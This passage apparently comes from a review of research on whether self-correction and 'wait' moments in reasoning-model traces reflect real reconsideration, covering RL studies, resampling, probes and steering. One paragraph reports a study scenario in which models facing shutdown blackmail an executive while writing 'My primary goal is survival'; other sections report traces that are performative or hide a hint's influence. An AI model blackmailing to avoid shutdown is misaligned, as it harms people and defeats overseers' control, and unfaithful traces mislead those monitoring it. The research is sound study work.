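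Many of these reflections did not help. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the phrases appeared in responses with wrong answers. Some reflections confirmed or corrected an answer, but others replaced a right answer with a wrong one or repeated themselves without making progress. The researchers call the last two kinds superficial self-reflection.

The same team later ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues report that it also reflected on its work before any reinforcement learning. One response included the line "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning increased reflection but didn't create it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

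Having the habit can decide how much a model learns later. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on a game called Countdown. The player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can reach 32 by

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

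Both models started with similarly low scores, but after reinforcement learning Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and gave up on failing attempts much more often than Llama did. When the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples that contained these behaviours, it did as well as Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens didn't help, so longer responses alone can't explain the improvement.

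Llama improved just as much when all the worked examples ended in wrong answers, so it was evidently learning how to work on a problem, not memorizing solutions. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning builds on habits of trying and checking. But trying many combinations helps in Countdown, so the result supports trial and error more than restructuring.

Reinforcement learning can also make changes of approach harder to detect. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it made one attempt after another without commenting on them. A count of reconsideration phrases would fall, even though the model was still trying and rejecting solutions.

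Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy even if the model still rarely writes "wait". Kou and colleagues tracked the word across 120 models and checkpoints with up to 32 billion parameters. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained to imitate reasoning traces adopted the word.

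OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released checkpoints from every training stage. "Wait" was almost absent after pretraining. It appeared about 4 times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, whose training data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. R1-Zero's use of "wait" may have risen for a similar reason, since its base model already wrote the word occasionally, but Kou and colleagues did not test a model of that size.

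Other teams have also reported increases. *SRPO* (2025) describes reflection and backtracking as rare early in reinforcement learning and more frequent later. However, its count has the same weakness as DeepSeek's, because the list of phrases includes "but" and "maybe". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication in which the model learned to correct itself without adopting the "wait, wait" style. More reflection doesn't always help. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, describes "Oops moments" while training a 32-billion-parameter model. In one, the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check", added conditions that weren't in the problem and ended with a wrong answer.

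Longer traces are just as unreliable a sign of reflection, because training can lengthen them for another reason. DeepSeek's method scores each response and divides the effect by the number of tokens. A wrong response with a score of −0.58 gets about −0.0012 per token if it has 500 tokens and about −0.0003 if it has 2,000. Liu and colleagues point out that training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. When they removed the division, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer. Their pilot study also found that the number of reflective phrases didn't rise and fall with response length.

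A final experiment by Kou and colleagues shows how easily training can remove the word "Wait". They first used 512 correct traces to train a small model to begin sentences with the word, and the model then used it about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in a sample of more than three million tokens. It also disappeared almost entirely in a version with a much higher length limit, so shorter responses alone don't explain the loss.

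"Wait" can signal a real mistake. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in correct working and let OLMo-3 continue. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 47.1% of the errors and after 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the word had become a better, though still imperfect, signal of a mistake.

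## Experiments that remove, replace or resample parts of a trace

The word "wait" may still be useful in a trace that contains it, even though reinforcement learning can remove the word from a model's writing while the model's accuracy rises. To test whether a step affects the answer, researchers change the step and check whether the answer changes. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they keep unchanged.

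Suppose a model checks its result on line 50 of a 100-line trace. Researchers can delete that line and keep the other 99, but the model wrote the later lines after seeing the check, so they may repeat the check's result. Researchers can instead change a number in the check and make the model answer immediately. This shows whether the model uses the check, but gives it no chance to reason further. A third method, resampling, keeps only the first 49 lines and has the model generate the rest again. Researchers can also replace the whole trace with dots, which keeps its length but removes its content.

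### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) mainly used the second method. They call a step "true thinking" if it affects the model's answer and "decorative" if it has almost no effect. A later revision covers eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters.

To score a step, they make small random changes to its numbers, cut the trace off after it and add "The final result is". They then measure how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached after the full trace. They repeat this with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well:

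score = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₃ − *p*₄|)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and altered when the earlier steps are intact, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose a check repeats an earlier result. Altering the check might lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the earlier copy is still there. With the earlier steps altered, the check might be the only correct copy, so altering it could lower the probability from 0.45 to 0.05. The score would be (0.01 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or about 0.2, and the check would count as true thinking even though the model didn't strictly need it.

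Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By this threshold, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH problems were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model correctly simplified an expression to cot *x* and then repeated the algebra to check it. Changing a 1 to a 4 in the check made almost no difference. That alone is only a weak criticism, since a check that confirms a correct answer would leave the answer unchanged anyway.

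When Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, the model sometimes did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. They then took the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activity while it processed the check. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases, so the check often contained information that the model could use but hadn't used.

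Still, "decorative" is too strong for many of the low-scoring steps. Early in a long solution, the model may give the final answer a probability of 1% whether or not the current step contains an error. That step would score close to zero even if all the later work depended on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation. The method changes numbers, so it is also poorly suited to testing a remark such as "maybe the plus sign can change too". And a model that has to answer immediately can't resolve a conflict between its check and its earlier working, whereas OLMo-3 often wrote "wait" when Kou and colleagues let it continue after a planted error.

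The scores do help identify the steps that matter more to the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for an answer based on the rest. Accuracy held up well when they removed the lower-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Part of this is probably trivial, because a step that states the result should score highly and may be enough on its own to produce the answer. They also trained a smaller model on 300 shortened traces. The paper reports that this cut the length of the model's working by 66%, but its results table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488, which is a third. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%.

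### Resampling from every sentence

Changing part of a trace is a fairer test when the model can continue working afterward. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They took one right and one wrong trace for each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else in its place, then compared the final answers.

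Forcing an immediate answer and resampling gave different results about which sentences matter. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, did most to redirect the outcome. This makes sense, because once the plan is to multiply two numbers, the product is largely settled. Explicit checks of earlier work had less effect. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same contrast between plans or doubts and calculations.

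These results come from only ten problems, all chosen because the model sometimes solved them and sometimes failed. No sentence can raise the success rate on a problem that the model always solves.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first multiplied five by four and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19.

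The success rate fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12 as the model settled on 20. In sentence 12 the model raised the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count, which was the point it had missed, but the rate was still low. The rate rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model proposed converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the number needs 19 binary digits. The model then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecked its arithmetic and traced the error to the leading zero. Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence would have missed the rise at sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

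Bogdan and colleagues also found an effect when they blocked the network from using sentence 12, but it appeared about 30 sentences later, where the model detected the conflict, and again where it explained the error.

This is a real change of approach, and it led to the right answer. It is weaker evidence of restructuring, because converting to decimal is a standard method and the model was not at an impasse, since it had an answer but doubted it. The choice may also have been lucky, and only continuations where the conversion goes wrong could rule that out.

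A check can also influence a trace without improving it. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights, and answered 89. It had missed one 4 in the units place; the correct answer is 90. Near the end it wrote "Wait" and rechecked the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly. That sentence made a final answer like the incorrect one in the trace 41 percentage points more likely.

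### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may generate the same idea again. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives to sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and one of those two proposed converting to decimal, as the original sentence had. The researchers therefore left out continuations whose first sentence was too similar to the one it replaced.

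The idea can also return several sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. The success rates for the base-16 problem appear only in a graph, so the figures below are invented to show how much the choice of comparison can matter.

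| Continuations | Number | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 13 kept | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Sentence 13 resampled | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Of these, next sentence has a different meaning | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Of these, the idea never returns | 70 | 8 | 11% |

Depending on the comparison, sentence 13 would raise the success rate by 52, 65 or 74 percentage points. The 74-point figure is not necessarily the best estimate, because the continuations in which the idea never returns may include many where the model stopped early with its first answer. These could differ from the others in more ways than the missing idea.

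Macar and colleagues applied their method to a fictional scenario rather than to puzzles. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models blackmail him, and their traces often include statements such as "My primary goal is survival." It took about one to four attempts to remove these statements, and removing them barely changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. A model can therefore write an apparent reason for its behaviour that has little influence on what it does, and the same could be true of "I'm stuck" in a puzzle.

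The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences that the model generated at that point had much more. Experiments with handwritten edits could therefore underestimate how much a trace matters. On mathematics problems, however, the model continued as if nothing had changed after only 9% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 32% of its own, so this concern is weaker for the mathematical experiments that most research on "aha moments" relies on.

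### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, changed the traces that a model learns from, whereas the experiments above all change the traces of a finished model. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a record of the squares that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had considered and their estimated costs. For some models, the researchers shuffled these records so that each maze was paired with the record from a different maze.

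| Training data | Mazes solved | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Paths with the right search records | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Paths with shuffled search records | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The models trained with shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they did slightly better than those trained with the right records. When both were trained on a more open type of maze and tested on cave-like ones, the models with shuffled records solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the others. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can help a model for reasons unrelated to the meaning a person would read in it.

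That conclusion is sound for these mazes, but it doesn't show that a model trained on relevant traces ignores them. A model that always sees irrelevant traces can learn to work out the path without them. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. This suggests that models can learn to rely on a trace or to disregard it, but have trouble when they can't tell which to do.

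The models trained on the right records also produced correct answers after invalid traces. On mazes like those they had trained on, 97.7% of the correct answers followed a valid trace. In a separate test on harder mazes, 51.8% did. But a single illegal operation makes the whole trace invalid, so longer traces are more likely to fail, as in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If each of 800 operations had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 45% of traces would be valid.

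The team, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, draws a broader lesson in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which includes R1's "aha" among the passages people over-interpret. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words themselves hardly matter. The maze results support this possibility, but they come from tiny models with a vocabulary of 944 symbols, tested on a single kind of task. The team reports largely consistent results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model, again on mazes.

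### Rows of dots

An even more extreme replacement removes the words altogether. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, when it adds each digit separately and drops the tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work:

10 + 73 → 83

83 + 27 → 00

On lists of 12 items, the model was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing. With a row of dots before the answer, its accuracy rose to 100%. On a second task, finding pairs in a disguised list, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%.

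The dots contain no information, but the network does new computation at each one. Because no sum depends on another, it can use one dot to add the first pair, another to add the second, and so on, and then look for a third item that completes any of the sums.

The model learned to use the dots when half of its training examples had all the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it with dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. It also didn't learn to use the dots from worked solutions in which earlier results determined the next step, as they usually do when people solve problems.

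At the time, commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions, but some newer models benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on questions that require adding two facts, and that filler made of counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The models had seen a few examples with filler but needed no special training. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had no question to process yet.

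A passage in which a model reconsiders its work without adding anything useful could still improve accuracy slightly by making the trace longer. Deleting the passage would then lower accuracy even if its words were irrelevant, so a careful test would replace it with filler of the same length.

### When the model needs what it wrote

Dots can't replace written steps when each step depends on the one before. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in a row before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result from the first layer onward when it computes the next token. A dot allows more computation but doesn't carry a result forward. Pfau and colleagues explain that this is why written steps can help with problems such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a large graph, while dots shouldn't.

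*State over Tokens* (2025) describes the trace in these terms, as a way for a process to continue across separate rounds of computation, so a model may depend on its trace even if the English in it poorly explains what the network is doing. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this with experiments on multiplying long numbers and on dynamic programming, where a solver builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols made little difference, so the model needed the results but not the sentences around them. Replacing each number with a single special token did better than ordinary written steps on five-digit multiplication but worse on dynamic programming, where the numbers were larger.

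Changing what a trace contains can also change the answer, as happened when researchers planted wrong starts in grid puzzles or removed the earlier working on rebuses. Macar and colleagues found a subtler effect with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 questions where the hint worked. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint.

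The model chose the wrong answer more often as more of the trace was moved to a prompt without the hint, and the increase was usually gradual. If the model had made its decision from the hint and the text had played no part, the text should have had little effect without the hint. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, so the hint seems to have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reconsideration never matters.

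These experiments need a model that researchers can stop and restart partway through its trace, which rules out models whose traces are hidden. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers on both sides of the debate accept that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Even in Kimi K2.6, a large model, about a third of the steps on MATH had almost no measurable effect. But MATH is easy for a model of that size, so it may have been able to solve the problems without most of its trace.

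## Measurements inside the network

A model that has the answer from the first line can write much the same trace as one still searching for it. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by measuring the network's internal activity while it writes. Similar measurements can help show whether the answer a model is heading toward really changes when it writes "wait", and whether models can change course before they learn to reason at length.

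### Reading the answer early

For every token, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers train probes on activations from many traces. If a probe can predict a model's final answer from the activations in the first few lines of a trace, those activations already contain information about the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. They used MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options, so the probe only has to predict a letter.

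They compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut off the trace, prompted the model to answer at once, and measured the probability it gave each answer letter. In the other method, Gemini 2.5 Flash read only the text of the trace so far and named the answer the model seemed to be settling on, if there was one. When the probe finds the answer and this text monitor doesn't, the activations contain information about the answer that isn't yet in the text.

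A probe given the activations for one token at a time predicted R1's final answers on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, little better than guessing. A probe that combined the activations for all the tokens so far averaged 88%, but a probe this flexible might be computing the answers itself. To rule that out, Boppana and colleagues trained another on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is a weak control, because random labels contain nothing that a probe could learn and apply to new questions. Better evidence is that probes failed on roughly the first 20 layers of R1 and worked on later ones, even though the question's words are available from the start. The evidence is less clear for gpt-oss-120b, because probes had some success even on its first few layers.

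Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. On an easy question the final answer is nearly always the correct one, so a probe can predict it from any signal of which option fits best, even if later layers don't use that signal. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Forced answering comes closer, because the model itself produces the answer letter, but it measures what the model would answer if interrupted. In two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, perhaps because the models gave whichever option they were considering when the trace was cut off.

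### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from near the start, while the text monitor became accurate much later. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

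On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how quickly the probe and the monitor improved, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the hard questions.

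Part of the lag comes from instructing the monitor to name no answer rather than guess too early. But the instructions were the same for both tests, so they can't explain why the results differ. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so they might have missed answers on the harder test. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same pattern, so the difference between easy and hard questions is probably real.

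Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the accuracy of a probe on the smallest model trained on R1's output started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. Larger models have presumably memorised more of the answers. A model that saw III = III + III in training may therefore be recalling the answer, and any struggle it describes could be like R1's with the "New World Order".

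The probes can also save computation. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as a probe was 95% confident, they used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, they used half as many tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. R1 therefore wrote much of its text after a probe could already predict the answer, even on hard questions.

### What a "wait" is worth

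The same study tested whether the reconsidering in a trace is also performative. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each step (usually a paragraph) where a model questioned its earlier reasoning, had a sudden realisation or backtracked. The researchers called a trace confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514 were confident. The table gives the number of labelled events per step.

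| Event | R1, confident | R1, other traces | gpt-oss-120b, confident | gpt-oss-120b, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

These events were about twice as common per step when the model was less confident. That is good evidence that they aren't pure habit, but it is much weaker than the paper's abstract, which says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that confident traces contained about 28% of its steps. Their share of the events would then be

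0.28 × 0.020 ÷ 0.038 ≈ 0.15

About one event in seven came from a trace in which the probe was confident throughout. The other traces didn't necessarily contain a large shift, since a trace that stayed at 85% from start to finish would also count as less confident.

Sometimes the text and the probe change together. On a question about what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, R1 first treated the line as Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's output changed. This is one of the clearest examples of a model dropping an unhelpful interpretation of a problem. But R1 wasn't at an impasse, because it had an answer and was increasingly confident in it.

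Boppana and colleagues also tested whether reconsiderations, such as writing "wait", consistently come before or after shifts in the model's answer. They counted a shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 points between two steps, then checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times, which suggests that the wording follows the change. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the wording tended to come before the shift, as it would if writing "wait" helped to cause the change. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the threshold, so the order remains unknown.

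### Text that continues after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked at every step for mismatches between a model's internal commitment to an answer and its written reasoning. They tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to an earlier layer to see which token that layer would already predict. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in it.

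Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the model commits to an answer at step 2 but doesn't write it until step 8. The two measures disagree on steps 2 through 7 and agree on the other four, so agreement is 40%. Across all models and seven sets of problems, average agreement was 61.9%.

Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of simple logic and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning test. Because the measure is based only on the correct answer, a model that is confidently wrong from start to finish scores 100%. ProsQA questions have two possible answers, so a model that was guessing could give each one a probability of 0.5 and count as committed.

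These properties may explain an apparent conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, in which Boppana and colleagues found closer tracking on hard questions. Li, Yang and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lowest where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, but this result depends heavily on ProsQA. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement was between 69% and 82% for all nine models, although some of that agreement may come from traces that never found the correct answer.

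The most common mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step during which the reading of the answer hardly changed. The researchers call these confabulated steps and interpret them as text written after the answer had settled. Two experiments support this. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing comparable steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same trace at a random step.

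*The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports something similar for Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics. For most of the problems the model solved, its answer had settled about halfway through the trace. This fits the labelled traces from the much larger Qwen3-32B, which spent over half its tokens on verification on such problems.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested whether models use the information that the lens reads. Activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. The researchers identified the direction associated with the correct answer and subtracted it:

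new activations = old activations − α × (part along the answer direction)

This changed whether the answer was right in up to 38% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one, though the second figure comes from only 20 problems. The researchers tried α at 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the setting with the largest effect. Only α = 1 removes the answer's part exactly. With α = 10, that part becomes −9 times its original size, which pushes the model hard away from the answer. The experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but it may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on that direction.

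### Looking for reflection itself

Researchers have also looked for internal signs of reflection, with mixed success. *Understanding Aha Moments* compares four models trained on R1's output with ordinary models of the same size, on logic puzzles and the Countdown number game. At the start of each sentence, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to words such as "wait" and "hmm" relative to words such as "calculate" and "first":

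score = log(probability of reflective words ÷ probability of calculating words)

The score rose with difficulty in both groups. The average stayed below zero in the ordinary models but passed zero in the others, meaning that reflective openings became the more likely kind there.

The paper also treats improbable sentences as signs of uncertainty, and short remarks such as "Hmm" were often improbable. But a model can assign a high probability to an answer and still have many ways to begin its next sentence. "Good." was one of the least probable sentences in one of the small models.

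The paper also reports that ordinary models represent easy and hard problems more distinctly in deeper layers, while the R1-trained models blur the distinction. It suggests that this blurring helps with hard problems by making them appear simpler. The evidence is a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, where values near zero mean that the groups overlap. The score fell from 0.007 to −0.045 in the R1-trained 7-billion-parameter model and rose from −0.010 to 0.010 in its ordinary counterpart. None of these values indicates real clusters, so the explanation has little support.

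*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with ordinary kinds of step. GPT-5 sorted passages from three models into eight operations, including recalling a formula, breaking up a problem and doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a probe ranked a passage of the right kind above one of another kind 94% of the time. A classifier that only counted words did so 85% of the time, and one that only used the passage's position did so 72% of the time. The same word also had different activations depending on the operation around it.

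This shows that the networks represent the kind of step they are writing, and that the probe doesn't depend only on cue words. But the finding doesn't reveal anything hidden from the reader, because GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text. Jeong and colleagues warn against treating the labels as the model's underlying cognitive states. None of the eight operations is backtracking or restructuring.

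The probe identified operations almost as well in passages with factual errors (95.5%) as in comparable passages without them (97.1%). A network can therefore represent a step as a deduction even when the deduction is wrong.

### Directions that produce backtracking

Researchers use probes to read information from a network and steering to test what they can change in it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), averaged a model's activations around passages where it backtracked and subtracted its overall average. Adding the resulting direction while the model wrote made it backtrack more, and subtracting it made it backtrack less. This worked in three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

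The direction for backtracking partly overlapped with one for expressing uncertainty, as expected if uncertainty often leads to backtracking. The main results measure how often the models backtracked, not whether their answers improved.

One of the paper's examples, a riddle, is close to an insight problem. It describes something that contains cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. R1 first writes about a city without residential buildings, then writes, "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and eventually gives the answer, a map. The new idea changes what "cities" means, much as the matchstick solver stops treating a plus sign as fixed. But the riddle is very well known, so the answer may have been present in the network from the start. A probe for the answer might show whether it was, which steering can't do.

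In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction exists before reasoning training. They took traces from a Llama model trained on R1's output and ran the same text through its base model. They calculated a direction from each network, using positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

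Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Adding either model's direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore had part of what backtracking needs, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. The direction has little connection to the network's output for the word "wait", so it doesn't simply make that word more likely. However, random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, and counting two words is a crude measure of backtracking.

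The direction was a poor probe for backtracking because it was active throughout the traces, including where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred when it was inactive. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without predicting when it will happen. Nor does a probe's success at predicting an answer show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Ward, Lin and colleagues wrote in a forum post about the work that they were still unsure what the direction represents, and that tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

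Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason by steering them. They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences automatically into 5 to 15 kinds of step and trained one steering direction for each kind. The base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a kind of step and added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

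They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered. On MATH-500, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the steered version 81.8% and the version trained by reinforcement learning 95.8%:

(81.8 − 61.1) ÷ (95.8 − 61.1) ≈ 0.60

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the difference for four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. It recovered about 8% for four models trained to imitate R1's traces. The paper's figure of 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

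Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The controls support the claim that the kind of step matters. Choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20% to 28% for the two models tested, compared with about 77% for the full method, and random directions made accuracy worse. But the steered base model still relies on the trained model to determine when to steer, and training also set the directions and their strength. The researchers acknowledge that the poor results for the models trained by imitation could reflect a failure to find the right directions.

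Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained on R1's output, and in both, steering failed to make the base model behave like the trained one. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote no reconsideration phrases in the earlier comparison of base models, whereas Qwen2.5 models did. Some base models therefore seem to have more of these abilities than others. The steering directions were trained mainly on mathematics, so these results don't show whether any base model can restructure an unfamiliar puzzle.

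### When a change of belief helps

Traces with a change of approach were usually less accurate, but models may still often reconsider because they are really uncertain, since a real change of belief can be for the worse. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict the model's final answer, so they don't distinguish a correction from a move from a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it starts to doubt its answer to a four-option question. If it then switched to one of the other three at random, it would be right only if its first answer was wrong and it happened to pick the correct replacement:

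0.4 × ⅓ ≈ 0.13

Its accuracy would fall from 60% to 13%, even though every switch would be a real change of belief. Actual models choose better, but they still need something to lead them to the right alternative. On the rebuses, the two Qwen models often replaced one wrong answer with another, especially when researchers removed the models' earlier working.

Models reconsider mostly when their confidence is low, on attempts that were already likely to fail, which also makes reconsideration look worse than it is. A fair test has to change the reconsideration and keep the rest of the attempt the same.

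*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) studies OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a task based on the Tower of Hanoi. Both models solved about 95% of the puzzles. The researchers identified six main patterns in the traces, including drawing an analogy, planning strategically as a person might, and searching systematically. The same model can therefore reach a solution in quite different ways, which is one reason to doubt that a single sequence of stages describes them all.

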